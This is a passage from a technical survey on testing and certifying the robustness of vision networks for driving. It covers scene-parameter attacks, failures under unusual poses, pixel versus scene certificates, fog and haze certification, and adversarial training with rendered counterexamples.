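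### From a pixel attack to a scene attack

A scene attack replaces the free change δ with a change in the scene parameters θ. With a differentiable renderer, the chain rule gives the gradient to follow:

∇_θ L = Jᵀ ∇ₓL, with J = ∂R/∂θ.

The matrix J records how much each pixel value changes when each parameter changes. One step of the attack is

θₜ₊₁ = Π_Θ( θₜ + α · J(θₜ)ᵀ ∇ₓL(R(θₜ), y) ),

where Π_Θ pulls parameters back into their range, as Π did for pixels. Apart from that projection, Liu and colleagues use the same update. For a detector, the true box moves with θ as well, which adds a second term to the gradient.

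A scene attacker can change pixels only through the renderer, as an example with two pixels shows. Suppose the loss rises by 0.2 for each grey level added to the first pixel and falls by 0.1 for each level added to the second. A pixel attacker would brighten the first and darken the second. But suppose raising the sun by one degree brightens the first pixel by 3 levels and the second by 1. The scene attacker can't change the pixels separately, so each degree raises the loss by 0.2 × 3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.5. The attacker therefore raises the sun, even though brightening the second pixel lowers the loss.

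Liu and colleagues described the lighting with 49 coefficients for each of three colours, which let the light vary only smoothly with direction. The attack usually took fewer than 10 steps, or a few seconds. In one example, some pixel values changed by 209 grey levels, about 82% of the full range, and the image still looked fairly realistic. When they used a model of natural skylight with only three parameters, failures still existed but were harder to find. A test may therefore find fewer failures the more it restricts the lighting to what the sky can produce, and a result for freely chosen lighting is weak evidence about ordinary daylight.

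Standard renderers do not supply J. One can then estimate the gradient by rendering the scene twice for each parameter, once with the parameter slightly raised and once with it slightly lowered:

∂L/∂θᵢ ≈ [ L(θᵢ + h/2) − L(θᵢ − h/2) ] / h.

Alcorn and colleagues used this method with h = 0.001 to move and rotate objects. They had 9 numbers to adjust, so each step needed 18 renders. Adjusting the pixels of a standard ImageNet picture would need about 300,000 evaluations per step, so the method suits scenes much better than pixels. When they tried to make a classifier give particular wrong labels, the median success rate was 92% with these estimated gradients, 78% with random search and 32% with the gradients of a differentiable renderer. The last figure isn't strictly comparable because the two renderers had different settings, but the differentiable renderer's gradients were also very noisy.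 *UNDREAM* (2025) connects a differentiable renderer to a photorealistic simulator built on Unreal Engine.

Hamdi and colleagues searched for failures without using gradients. For each of 12 kinds of object, they rendered 20,000 random scenes described by eight parameters, including camera distance, camera angle and light angle. They kept the 100 scenes on which the detector YOLOv3 did worst and trained a small generative network to produce similar parameter settings. They counted a failure whenever the detector's confidence in the true class was too low. It failed on 45.7% of random scenes and 80.5% of scenes from the best version of the generator. The difference was larger for the driving network, which on a straight road failed in 8% of random settings and all of the generated ones.

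An engineer can then look at what the generated scenes have in common. YOLOv3 tended to fail on views from above the front or rear of an object. But a camera behind a windscreen seldom looks down on a truck, so the 80.5% does not estimate how often the detector would fail in traffic.

### Familiar objects in random poses

The best-known result for this view comes from *Strike (with) a Pose*. Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 3D models and kept the 30 that looked most realistic and that Inception-v3 recognised with high confidence. Twenty were vehicles, such as a school bus and a fire engine, and the other ten included a traffic light and a street sign. As a baseline, they rendered each object upright, turning it in steps of 30 degrees at three distances from the camera. Inception-v3 classified 83.23% of these 1,080 images correctly, compared with 77.45% of ordinary ImageNet photographs.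 (The selection of models helps to explain why the renders scored higher.)

They then drew poses at random. Each object could turn by any angle about all three axes, and its centre could be anywhere in the frame, at a wide range of distances. The background was plain, and they repeated the test in bright, medium and dark light. For the median object, Inception-v3 classified only 3.09% of the images correctly.

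Changes in lighting affected accuracy much less than changes in pose. For each object, Alcorn and colleagues measured the largest gap in accuracy between any two of the three light levels, and the median gap was 2.29 percentage points. That is small compared with a fall of 80 points, though not when accuracy is only 3%. Changing the light cannot lower accuracy much when it is already close to zero, so the experiment is weak evidence that lighting is harmless for objects in ordinary poses.

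The 3% also doesn't measure a failure rate for driving, because most random poses put a bus on its side or upside down, and some put it so close that it fills the frame. Alcorn and colleagues acknowledge that assigning every possible pose to a class is an ill-posed task. Vehicles on a road are nearly always upright, so the baseline of upright views is probably closer to what a car encounters, though it leaves out overturned trucks, which a car must also avoid.

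Alcorn and colleagues also found that small changes could cause errors, which is more relevant to driving. They started from poses that Inception-v3 had classified correctly and changed one parameter at a time. The smallest change that caused an error was typically a 10-degree turn about the vertical axis, 8 degrees of pitch, or a 5.4% change in the object's area in the image. However, these starting poses came from the random draws, and many may already have been close to failure.

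Other networks shared many of these failures. Alcorn and colleagues took poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with at least 90% confidence and tested AlexNet and ResNet-50, two other ImageNet classifiers, on them. Both failed on more than 99% of the poses. YOLOv3, a detector with different training data, failed on 75.5%, though it correctly detected 81% of a comparison set that Inception-v3 had classified correctly. Such a test finds weaknesses that many networks share, but it can hardly rank networks that all score close to zero.

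These networks are now old, but *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested newer models alongside people. Both saw 51 kinds of object, upright and rotated, and chose between two labels for each image. Every pure vision network recognised at least 50 of the 51 upright objects, but the best of them scored only 70.1% on the rotated ones, where guessing would give 50%. People with unlimited time scored 98.9%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vision-language model from Google, scored 97.7%. The test was somewhat unfair to the networks, because the researchers had chosen almost half of the rotated images from those that another network had misidentified. Even on the remaining rotated images, the best pure vision network scored only 82%.

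GPT-4 and Claude, two other vision-language models of the time, also lost accuracy when the objects turned, so scale and language training do not guarantee robustness to pose. Robotics models can be sensitive to viewpoint too. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites an evaluation in which changes to the camera cut success rates from over 90% to below 30% for models that convert camera images and instructions into robot actions.

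### When stability becomes blindness

One objection to pixel norms is that they leave out the changes that matter. A stronger theoretical objection is that robustness to large enough pixel changes requires the network to be insensitive to changes that should affect its output. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) calls this excessive invariance and illustrates it with an ImageNet photograph of a tennis ball and two altered copies. One copy has an almost invisible change spread over the whole picture, with an l-2 size of 24.3. The other, in which the ball has been removed to leave a strawberry, has a smaller change of 23.2.

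A network should give the same answer for the first copy, where the change is invisible, and a different one for the second, where the ball is gone. If its answer is stable under every change up to 24.3, it must still answer "tennis ball" for the second copy. With a radius below 23.2, its answer can change when the ball is missing, but the radius no longer covers the invisible change. No single radius works for both copies, because the l-2 norm adds up squared pixel differences regardless of what the pixels show.

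Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, state this generally. For an image x, let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives the picture a different true label:

ε*(x) = min { ‖δ‖ : the true label of x + δ is a different class }.

Where the norm disagrees with human judgement, some changes larger than ε* don't affect the correct label. A budget below ε* doesn't protect the network against those changes, but raising it above ε* makes the network miss a change that does alter the label. Tramèr and colleagues add that this problem is unavoidable in any image dataset with small objects, because hiding a small object takes only a small l-2 change.

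Distant pedestrians are small objects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pedestrian covers 10 by 25 pixels and differs from the road behind her by 40 grey levels in each colour. Removing her from the image changes 750 pixel values, and the l-2 size of the change is

(40/255) · √750 ≈ 4.3.

Brightening an entire frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels by one grey level would be invisible, but the change has an l-2 size of about 9.8, more than twice that of removing the pedestrian. At double the distance, she covers a quarter as many pixels, and removing her takes a change of only 2.1.

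Adding the pedestrian to a picture of an empty road is also a change of 4.3. If a network is stable within 4.3 of the empty road, it will still label the road empty when she is there, which is the more dangerous error. If a network answers both pictures correctly, the stable regions around them cannot overlap, so their radii can add up to at most 4.3. If the radii are equal, neither can exceed about 2.1. The guarantee that Mangal and colleagues defend assumes that images with different labels lie at least 2ε apart. This pair violates that assumption at an l-2 budget of 3, the size Chen and colleagues used to train their networks.

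This problem affects the l-infinity norm less, because whether a budget allows an object to be erased depends on the object's contrast with its background, not its area. Erasing the pedestrian means changing some pixels by 40 levels, which a budget of 8 doesn't allow. But if she wears a dark coat at dusk and differs from the road by only 6 levels, a change within the budget can erase her. Fog lowers contrast too, so a fixed l-infinity budget is most likely to be too large in the conditions where pedestrians are hardest to see.

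The experimental evidence for excessive invariance comes mainly from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Tramèr and colleagues altered digits until people read them as different digits, changing each pixel by no more than 0.3 or 0.4 of the full range. One network had a certified accuracy of at least 87% at 0.4. On 50 digits that one of the researchers altered by hand, the network agreed with human readers only 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the network would keep the original label, which was often no longer the right one.

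Adversarial training made this worse. On digits that people relabelled after changes of at most 0.3, an ordinary network gave the new label 33% of the time, and a network trained with PGD at that budget never did. A budget of 0.3 is about ten times the largest used in driving studies, 8/255, so we can't infer from the digits how often a road detector would have this problem. Tramèr and colleagues found some loss of agreement with people even at budgets below 0.1, but 0.1 is still about three times 8/255.

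A better distance would be small exactly when the meaning stays the same. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the recognition task itself, because anyone who had it could classify a new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. Scene tests avoid this problem because θ records whether a pedestrian is still there, so there is no need to infer it from the pixels.

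### Are rendered failures real?

One objection to scene tests is that a network may fail on a rendered image because of a flaw in the rendering, such as missing reflections. Liu and colleagues' renderer, for example, handles only matt surfaces and light that travels directly from the source to the object to the camera.

Several groups have compared renders with real images. Alcorn and colleagues matched 56 renders to photographs of the same objects in the same poses, and Inception-v3 gave the same top label for both in 71% of pairs. They also collected 150 photographs that the network had misclassified and rendered the same poses. The network failed on 98.3% of the renders when the photograph showed an unusual view, but got about 45% right when the photograph looked like an ordinary ImageNet picture. Tests on renders can therefore miss failures, because renders may be easier to recognise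 than the real object.

Hamdi and colleagues photographed toy models from angles at which YOLOv3 had failed in simulation, and the detector made the same mistake on a real toy car. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) reports rebuilding 53 rendered cabin scenes in a real vehicle, using items such as a phone, a baby seat and a doll. The work took up to six hours, and the reported reconstruction validity was 100%. This shows that the rendered scenes were physically possible, but not how closely a model's failures on them match its failures on the real scenes.

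Training results also support this. Liu and colleagues took 500 photographs of oranges under projected light patterns in a laboratory. Networks with ordinary training classified 4.6% of them correctly. Adding 100 rendered images with random lighting to the training set raised this to 40.4%, and choosing the lighting adversarially raised it to 65.8%. Accuracy on the ordinary test set stayed at about 77% in all three cases. The experiment covered one kind of object in one laboratory, so the result is preliminary, as Liu and colleagues say, but the networks clearly learned something from the renders that carried over to photographs.

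Testers can therefore answer the objection for pose and, with less evidence, for lighting by recreating a sample of the failures and counting how many persist. The objection still holds for weather, because fog of a given density is much harder to produce on a real road and none of these comparisons tried to do so.

### Who chooses the range?

The result of a scene test depends on the limits set for the scene parameters θ. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, the same network scored 83% or 3% on the same 30 objects, depending on which poses Alcorn and colleagues allowed. A supplier could therefore pass a test by setting limits that exclude low sun.

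Defenders of scene-change tests can reply that a pixel budget such as 8/255 is a human choice too, and that it corresponds to nothing on a road. The operational design domain at least gives a reason for each limit, so the range isn't arbitrary. If the car must work with the sun 5 degrees above the horizon, the test has to include that angle. But results from different test designers still won't be comparable unless they agree on a range.

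A test that reports the smallest scene change that causes a failure also needs a way to measure the distance between scenes, and there is no natural one. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes a proposal to define a similarity function directly on scene descriptions, but someone still has to choose that function.

The choice of parameters matters more than the choice of limits, and the reply is weaker on this point. Hamdi and colleagues varied three parameters in their driving test because each data point took about 15 minutes to simulate. A search over camera height, camera pitch and weather cannot find a failure caused by a mattress on the road. A pixel norm doesn't require a list of parameters, but it covers only small changes to images already in the test set, so it would also miss the mattress unless one of those images showed it.

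### What a finite search can establish

A scene search that finds no failure still leaves most of the range untested. Eight parameters with only ten values each give 100 million combinations. The driving network that failed under 8% of random settings failed under all of the generated ones, which shows how badly a tester can be misled by testing the wrong settings.

Random sampling can put an upper limit on the average failure rate, but not on the worst case. If N scenes drawn independently from a stated distribution produce no failures, then with 95% confidence the failure rate under that distribution is below about 3/N. For example, 10,000 scenes without a failure give a limit of 0.03%.

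PGD has the same weakness, but pixel certificates do not. They provide a kind of proof that an ordinary scene search does not, although researchers have begun to certify networks directly over ranges of scene parameters.

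## Whether a guarantee against pixel changes covers a rendered change

A pixel certificate guarantees robustness to a scene change only while the changed image stays inside the certified radius. The size of the scene change it covers depends on how quickly the pixel values change with the scene.

Take one scene parameter θ, such as the height of the sun or the angle of the camera, and suppose that the renderer R changes the image by at most L for each unit of θ:

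‖R(θ′) − R(θ)‖ ≤ L · |θ′ − θ|.

Suppose also that a certificate guarantees the network's answer for every image within r of R(θ). The new image R(θ′) lies inside that radius whenever L · |θ′ − θ| ≤ r, so the certificate covers every scene change with

|θ′ − θ| ≤ r / L.

L can be the largest norm, anywhere in the range, of J, the matrix used in scene attacks that gives the change in each pixel value per unit of scene change. When several parameters change together, the bounds on their pixel changes must add up to no more than the radius r, so the condition becomes L₁|Δθ₁| + L₂|Δθ₂| + … ≤ r.

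### How much of a scene fits inside a pixel radius

The simplest scene change is a uniform shift in brightness, which adds the same amount c to every pixel value. For a standard 224-by-224 colour image, the l-2 size of the shift is √150,528 · c, or about 388c. A certified l-2 radius of 1.0 therefore covers a shift of at most 1/388 of the full range, or about 0.66 of one grey level. A camera that stores whole grey levels couldn't record a shift that small. On a full 1,920-by-1,080 frame, the same radius covers only a tenth of a level.

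The l-infinity norm is much better suited to a uniform shift. Changing every value by c gives a norm of c, so a budget of 8/255 covers a shift of 8 levels.

Movement uses up the budget far faster. When a sharp edge between black and white moves by one pixel, the pixels it crosses change by the full 255 levels. A good renderer blends the two sides in each edge pixel according to how much of the pixel each side fills, so a budget of 8 levels covers a movement of 8/255, or about 0.03, of a pixel. If the camera sees 90 degrees across 224 pixels, one pixel at the centre of the image spans about half a degree, so the certificate covers a camera turn of about 0.016 degrees.

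The table gives these results and one for haze, which mixes each pixel with a haze colour. The haze row uses an illustrative haze colour that differs from the clear image by 80 levels (root mean square) and by 200 levels at the darkest pixel. The last row uses a single vertical black-white edge 100 pixels tall.

| Scene change | Covered by an l-2 radius of 1.0 | Covered by an l-infinity budget of 8/255 |
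|---|---|---|
| Uniform brightening or dimming | 0.66 grey level | 8 grey levels |
| Haze, as a share of the mixture | 0.8% | 4% |
| Turn of the camera | 0.03° | 0.016° |

A pixel certificate can cover slight dimming and very light haze, but not a change of pose. Turning the camera by one degree exceeds the l-infinity budget by a factor of about 60, and a turning car's outline moves across the image in the same way. A cruder renderer that colours each pixel entirely black or entirely white has no finite Lipschitz constant L, because a pixel's value jumps when an edge crosses it.

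A tester could prove robustness across a whole range of scene changes by rendering the scene at closely spaced settings and certifying each image, provided the intervals covered by the certificates overlap. For the 10-degree camera turn in the example above, that takes about 310 certificates, which is feasible, but a grid over three parameters with 300 settings each needs 27 million. Each certificate is also a new test at a new setting, so even if together they covered the whole range, the original image's certificate would not have predicted the result.

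### Where randomized smoothing gets its radius

A larger certified radius would help, but there is a limit to how large it can get. For big networks the radius usually comes from randomized smoothing, the vote over noisy copies of an image for which Cohen and colleagues gave the formula. Noise of standard deviation σ turns the image x into a cloud of images, and it turns a changed image x + δ into a second cloud of the same shape. If δ is short compared with σ, the clouds overlap heavily, and a network that nearly always answers "car" on one of them can't nearly always answer something else on the other. In the worst case, the share of votes for the leading class falls from p_A to

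Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ ),

while the runner-up's share rises from p_B to Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ ). Setting the two shares equal and solving for ‖δ‖ gives the certified radius. For example, a leading share of 99% can fall to 91% if δ is as long as σ, and to 63% if it is twice as long.

This argument uses only the network's votes, so it works for any architecture and size. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the formula is tight, meaning that no larger l-2 radius holds for every network with the same vote shares.

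The number of votes also limits the radius. *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (Sun, Mehra and colleagues, 2021) uses the usual 100,000 noisy copies per image and 99.9% confidence. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the lower bound on p_A is only 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. With σ = 0.5, the paper's noise level for ImageNet, the largest possible radius is 1.9, enough to cover a uniform brightness shift of 1.25 grey levels. Covering a shift of 8 levels would require a σ of about 3.2, which is more than 800 grey levels of noise on an image that has only 256.

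The guarantee also applies only to the result of the vote, not to the underlying network's own output, so a car that relied on it would have to run the vote on its camera images.

### Certified networks in fog

The certificate for a clear image doesn't cover the same scene in fog, but one can compute a new certificate for the foggy image. Sun and colleagues did this for the common corruptions and scored networks by their average certified radius, counting the radius as zero when the network was wrong.

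The table shows some of their results. All the networks were trained on noisy images. "Consistency" is an added penalty for giving different answers on noisy copies of the same image. FourierMix, their method, alters training images at all spatial frequencies.

| Test images | CIFAR-10, noise only | ImageNet, noise only | ImageNet, with consistency | ImageNet, with consistency and FourierMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
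| Untouched | 0.461 | 0.600 | 0.736 | 0.751 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.448 | 0.342 | 0.537 | 0.515 |
| Brightness | 0.439 | 0.419 | 0.551 | 0.544 |
| Contrast | 0.137 | 0.027 | 0.039 | 0.073 |
| Fog | 0.187 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.041 |

On ImageNet, the average radius of the basic network fell by 98% in fog. The consistency penalty made the certificates on unaltered images 23% larger but did not help in fog, so choosing between these two networks by certified radius would have brought no benefit on a foggy road. The certificates on the original images also cover hardly any brightening, yet the networks kept most of their radius on brightened images, so a network need not fail on a scene change that its certificate doesn't cover.

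The results on CIFAR-10 are more favourable. Two training methods designed to enlarge the radius raised it from 0.461 to 0.519 and 0.539 on untouched images, and from 0.187 to 0.222 and 0.232 in fog. The networks with larger radii on untouched images also had larger radii in fog, though fog still cut their radii by more than half.

On CIFAR-10, uncertified networks trained against corruptions remained accurate on the same images, so the corruptions there weren't too severe for recognition. Sun and colleagues blame the noise used in training. Random noise is equally strong at every spatial frequency, while photographs contain little at high frequencies, so training with it mainly makes the network robust to damage to fine detail. When they disturbed CIFAR-10 images at one frequency at a time, the average radius stayed below 0.3 across the low and middle frequencies for all three training methods.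 This matches the weakness to fog that adversarial training produced on CIFAR-10. FourierMix tripled the ImageNet radius in fog, but only to about a twentieth of its value on untouched images.

### Certified training on digits

Those networks are from 2021. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) is a newer comparison and concerns certified training, which trains a network to be both robust and easy to prove robust. Certified training relies on bound propagation, in which the verifier starts with an interval of possible values for each pixel and computes, layer by layer, an interval that must contain every possible output. For instance, if the inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, their sum lies between −2 and 2. A ReLU, a common network operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, narrows this to between 0 and 2. Certified training minimises the worst loss that such intervals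 allow, or an approximation to it.

Mao and colleagues tested the resulting networks on 15 corruptions of the MNIST digits. Certified training generally improved accuracy over ordinary training but failed on brightness, as did adversarial training. They found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, with more resistance to blur, noise and pixelation and less to changes in brightness and contrast.

An l-infinity certificate covers a uniform brightness shift up to its budget, so the brightness failure can show whether protection extends past that budget. Some of the networks had a budget of 0.3, and their certificates held for more than 93% of the digits. On those digits, brightening by up to 0.3 of the full range can't change a correct answer. If the network fails on many of them, the shift must have exceeded 0.3, and the protection evidently didn't extend much beyond the certified budget.

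The networks' ranking by certified accuracy didn't closely match their ranking on corrupted digits either. This is weak evidence, though, because the networks differed so little in certified accuracy that a real relationship would be hard to see. The six certified training methods scored between 93.64% and 93.95% at a budget of 0.3, and repeated runs of the same method varied by about 0.1 points.

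Digits are also very different from road scenes. An MNIST image has 784 grey values and shows one digit on a black background, with no depth and nothing blocking the view. Certified training lowers accuracy only slightly on these images, to 98.7% for the best method at a budget of 0.3, compared with 99.5% after ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the most accurate certified network classified 54% of untouched images correctly, compared with 91% after ordinary training, and had certificates for 35%. On ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, the best certified accuracy was 28%, with a budget of only 1/255. Networks this weak are not fit for use in a car, so there is little reason yet to ask whether the gains on corrupted digits would carry over.

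### Proving robustness to haze

Another approach is to certify over the scene parameter itself. The verifier then checks only the images that the parameter can produce, rather than a ball containing every small pixel change. With one parameter, these images form a curve through image space, and a proof about the curve can cover images much further from the original than a proof about a ball can.

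Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, did this for haze on speed-limit signs. They replace each pixel x by

x′ = (1 − ε) x + ε C,

where C is the haze colour and ε runs from 0 (clear) to 1 (nothing but haze). They then give a solver called Marabou the network's equations, this formula, the limits on ε, and the condition that some wrong class scores at least as high as the right one. If no solution exists, the network is right at every haze level up to the limit. A binary search finds the largest level for which this holds.

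For two small networks, one study compared the haze level that caused an error with the smallest l-infinity pixel change that caused one. On one sign, the first network failed at a smaller pixel change than the second (0.002 against 0.006) but tolerated more haze (0.623 against 0.525). On another sign, both failed at a pixel change of 0.002, but the first tolerated twice as much haze. Neither network was more robust on both measures in any of the six published examples. The examples were selected, however, and the pixel distances took only three values, so some of the ties in pixel distance may come from a coarse search.

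The same figures show how conservative the r/L rule is. On one sign, both networks withstood pixel changes of up to about 0.010. Even if no pixel differed from the haze colour by more than half the range, the rule would guarantee their answers only up to a haze level of 0.02. Their answers actually held up to haze levels of 0.760 and 0.810.

Proof also found an error that testing had missed. On one CIFAR-10 image, a search that tried individual haze levels reported the first error at 0.365. Marabou found one at 0.0723. The network went wrong there, recovered by 0.18, and failed again at 0.365. (This network was wrong on about half of all clear images, so one would expect erratic behaviour.)

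Paterson and colleagues also define contrast and blur by formula, but they only test these changes, without proving anything about them. The haze formula is linear in ε, which suits the solver, while the contrast formula divides by 1 − ε. Semantify-NN, an earlier tool they describe, handles colour shifts and lighting by adding layers in front of the network that turn the parameter into an image, so that existing pixel verifiers can check the combined network.

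Both tools assume that the formula accurately describes the scene change. Uniform haze is a fair assumption for a close crop of a sign, where everything is at about the same distance, but not for a street. The formulas for contrast and colour leave out shadows and reflections, which change with the light.

### Votes over viewpoints

Randomized smoothing can also add noise to scene parameters, such as the rotation angle or camera position, instead of to the pixels. It then takes a vote among the model's predictions on the resulting images. The certified radius is in degrees or metres.

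*Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) certifies robustness to rotations and shifts of a flat image. The proof requires that two changes in a row equal one larger change of the same kind. Turning an image by 10 degrees and then by 5 should equal turning it by 15, but each turn interpolates between pixels and rounds the result, so the images differ slightly. Fischer, Baader and Vechev therefore bound the interpolation error and include that bound in the certificate. *General Lipschitz* (2023) gives a numerical procedure for combinations of changes that do add up this way. *GSmooth* (2022) extends smoothing to changes that don't, such as pixelation and most kinds of blur, but with lower certified accuracy. All three methods still apply their changes to an existing image.

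Certifying against a real change of viewpoint requires a three-dimensional model of the object. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) models each object with a neural radiance field, a network that learns from photographs or rendered images what the object looks like from any direction. Its method, ViewRS, adds Gaussian noise to six camera parameters (three of rotation and three of position), renders 1,000 views, and takes the most common prediction. It then computes the certified radius with the formula of Cohen and colleagues. A radius of 0.1 in the paper's scaled units allows the camera to turn by up to 18 degrees about one axis, or by 7 or 3 degrees about the others. The radius limits the combined change in all six parameters, so if one changes by its full amount, the others cannot change at all.

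After training on difficult viewpoints, ResNet-50's certified accuracy rose from 41% to 77% and its average radius from 0.105 to 0.150. Architecture mattered at least as much. Swin-B, a transformer, reached 85% without viewpoint training and 90% with it. With 1,000 votes, the radius can't exceed about 0.25 for any network, which may explain some of the smaller gains for transformers.

These certificates cover much larger changes than a pixel certificate could, but they guarantee less than they seem to. As with pixels, the guarantee applies to the vote, and the network may still get individual views inside the radius wrong. A car can run the pixel vote itself by adding noise to its camera image, but it can't run the viewpoint vote because it has only one view of the truck ahead and no 3D model from which to render the others. ViewRS is therefore better understood as a measurement of how stable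 a network is around a viewpoint. It also assumes that the radiance field shows each object accurately, including from directions for which it has little data.

*Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) avoids the vote by bounding the images. Its scenes consist of up to 750,000 coloured, semi-transparent blobs, called Gaussian splats, whose positions and colours a program learns from photographs. The method computes the lowest and highest possible value of each pixel over a range of camera positions and angles. The hard part is working out which blob is in front. When several blobs could be in front, a simple calculation adds up all their colours, which moves the bound towards white. Li and colleagues avoid this by comparing the blobs in pairs.

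A network verifier could start from these pixel ranges. But because each pixel has its own range, the ranges also allow images that mix pixels from different camera positions. No camera could record these images, but they may make a proof fail even when every real view is safe. The guarantee also applies only to the learned scene, so it doesn't cover anything that the blobs misrepresent.

### Steering in fog, at night and in low sun

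The most complete attempt at certifying a driving network under weather and light so far is *Testing Between the Test Cases*, in which Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) certify networks that steer a simulated car directly from camera images. They reject pixel balls because a ball large enough to contain the night-time version of an image also contains images that no camera can form. Instead they render the same camera position in CARLA twice, clear and degraded, and certify every blend of the two:

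x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_degraded − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1.

Bound propagation then computes a limit on how far the steering can move from its value on the clear image. The range of s is split into 16 pieces to keep the bounds tight.

They compare the result with what the car can tolerate. It has 0.67 metres to spare on either side of its lane. At speed v and with wheelbase b, a constant steering error Δδ held for T seconds moves the car sideways by

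y = v² T² Δδ / (2b).

At 8.9 metres per second and with T = 1.85 seconds, the largest safe error is 0.84 degrees. The network is certified if the average deviation along the lap stays below 0.84 degrees for every combination of strengths, even when the strength changes from one position to the next.

On a highway, the certificates matched the results of simulated drives in all six tests with fog, night or low sun. The agreement is slightly less impressive because Ghalan and colleagues had chosen T using drives on that highway, though the verdicts didn't depend on its exact value. On a second road with tighter corners, they kept T fixed. A network trained only in clear conditions left its lane in fog, at night and in low sun, and got no certificate for any of them. A network trained on all the conditions stayed in its lane throughout, but got a certificate only for low sun.

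That last result shows a weakness in the criterion, which limits how much the weather changes the steering on average rather than how close the car comes to the edge of its lane. In low sun the car used up the entire 0.67 metres, while at night, where the network got no certificate, it strayed by only 0.30 metres. The network was also refused certificates for fog and night because of strengths that varied from position to position, which the simulated drives never included.

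Ghalan and colleagues also found that the deviation can peak at an intermediate strength. For the network trained in clear conditions, the deviation in low sun was 0.37 of the tolerance at full strength but 1.87 at s = 0.60. In fog, it was 0.69 at full strength and 1.01 at s = 0.41. They suggest that this explains why the car left its lane. But those drives took place at full strength, where the calculated deviation was within the tolerance, so something else must have contributed. Nobody has yet run drives at intermediate strengths.

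It is also unclear what the intermediate images represent. In fog, the contrast of an object at distance d falls roughly as e^(−βd), where β is the density. Suppose a dense fog leaves 74% of the contrast at 10 metres and 9% at 80 metres. Fog of half that density would leave 86% and 30%, but an equal blend of the clear and foggy images leaves 87% and 55%. The blend makes the distant car much easier to see than real thin fog would, so a certificate over s doesn't cover a range of fog densities.

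Ghalan and colleagues also tried a fog formula with a physical density. It reproduced CARLA's fog images fairly well, but they gave it up because the network reacted to it far more strongly than to the rendered fog. The same problem could affect any certificate based on a formula, including the one for haze on traffic signs. They had to leave out rain because CARLA renders it with random variation over time. They couldn't use real photographs either, because the clear and foggy pictures in the dataset they considered came from separate drives and differed in viewpoint as well as weather.

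The largest of the four certified networks has about 102,000 ReLU units and only steers. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) also covers driving controllers under altered camera images, and reports checks that take less than a second. It describes ResNet18 as more robust than NvidiaNet, a smaller steering network, because NvidiaNet failed one of the specifications.

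*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Păsăreanu, 2025) addresses larger perception networks without proofs about individual images. It measures how often the network errs on a dataset for each environmental condition, then proves a limit on the whole system's error probability as conditions change in any order. The case studies are an aircraft on a taxiway and a small simulated racing car that uses laser measurements. The method does not need an accurate renderer, but its datasets must represent their conditions well, and it limits the probability of failure instead of guaranteeing that none will occur.

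## Whether training against pixel attacks reduces scene failures

A network can get a changed scene right even when no pixel certificate covers it, so adversarial training might still reduce scene failures. Jain and colleagues reported the most direct driving test of this in 2019, in the first version of their paper on semantic counterexamples.

### Moved cars against attacked pixels

The experiment used SqueezeDet, a small detector designed for driving, and Virtual KITTI, a collection of computer-generated street scenes. A differentiable renderer called 3D-SDN turned each image into a description of its contents, including the position, orientation, colour and shape of each car. The attack changed this description in the direction that raised the detector's loss, and the renderer drew a new image from the changed description.

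Jain and colleagues first changed colour, weather, foliage, position, orientation and shape one at a time. These changes barely affected the detector's mAP, which was 99.4 on the unaltered images and between 98.2 and 99.7 on the altered ones. Moving and turning the cars together lowered it to 82, and deforming them as well lowered it to 65.9. All the later tests combined these three changes, so the experiment concerns geometry and has little bearing on fog or low sun.

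The detector's mAP fell from 85.95 on unaltered images to 57.78 on the main test set of 882 altered images. Jain and colleagues then replaced about a quarter of the 6,339 training images with either scene counterexamples or pixel-attacked images, and trained the detector further. In a shorter variant, they tuned the original detector on only the 1,547 new images.

| Further training | mAP on scene changes | mAP on unaltered images |
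|---|---|---|
| None | 57.78 | 85.95 |
| Ordinary images and scene counterexamples | 72.76 | 84.73 |
| Scene counterexamples alone | 72.63 | 79.1 |
| Ordinary images and pixel-attacked images | 56.7 | not given |
| Pixel-attacked images alone | 55.35 | not given |

Training on pixel-attacked images recovered none of the mAP lost to scene changes, whereas training on scene counterexamples recovered about half and only slightly reduced performance on unaltered images. After the pixel-attack training, mAP was a point or two lower than with no further training, but with one detector and no repeated runs, the difference is too small to count as harm.

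Recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds, barely changed in any of these tests. It was 93.63% on unaltered images and 93.17% on altered ones, so the scene attack didn't make the detector miss many more cars. The lower mAP probably came from false detections and from confidence scores that ranked wrong boxes above right ones. That would make sense because the attack targeted the part of the loss that trains the confidence score. In one published example, the detector reported pedestrians where there were none. Such an error can make a car brake hard for no reason, which is a different failure from missing a real pedestrian.

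Jain and colleagues explain the result geometrically. Realistic images occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible images, and the training set leaves parts of that surface uncovered. Scene counterexamples lie in the uncovered parts, so training on them fills the gaps. Pixel attacks push images off the surface, so training on them only adds coverage around images that the detector had already been trained on. The experiment doesn't separately test this conjecture, but it fits what Kindermans and Staats found in their artificial task, where most adversarial errors were on images that the task could never produce.

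### Training on both, in either order

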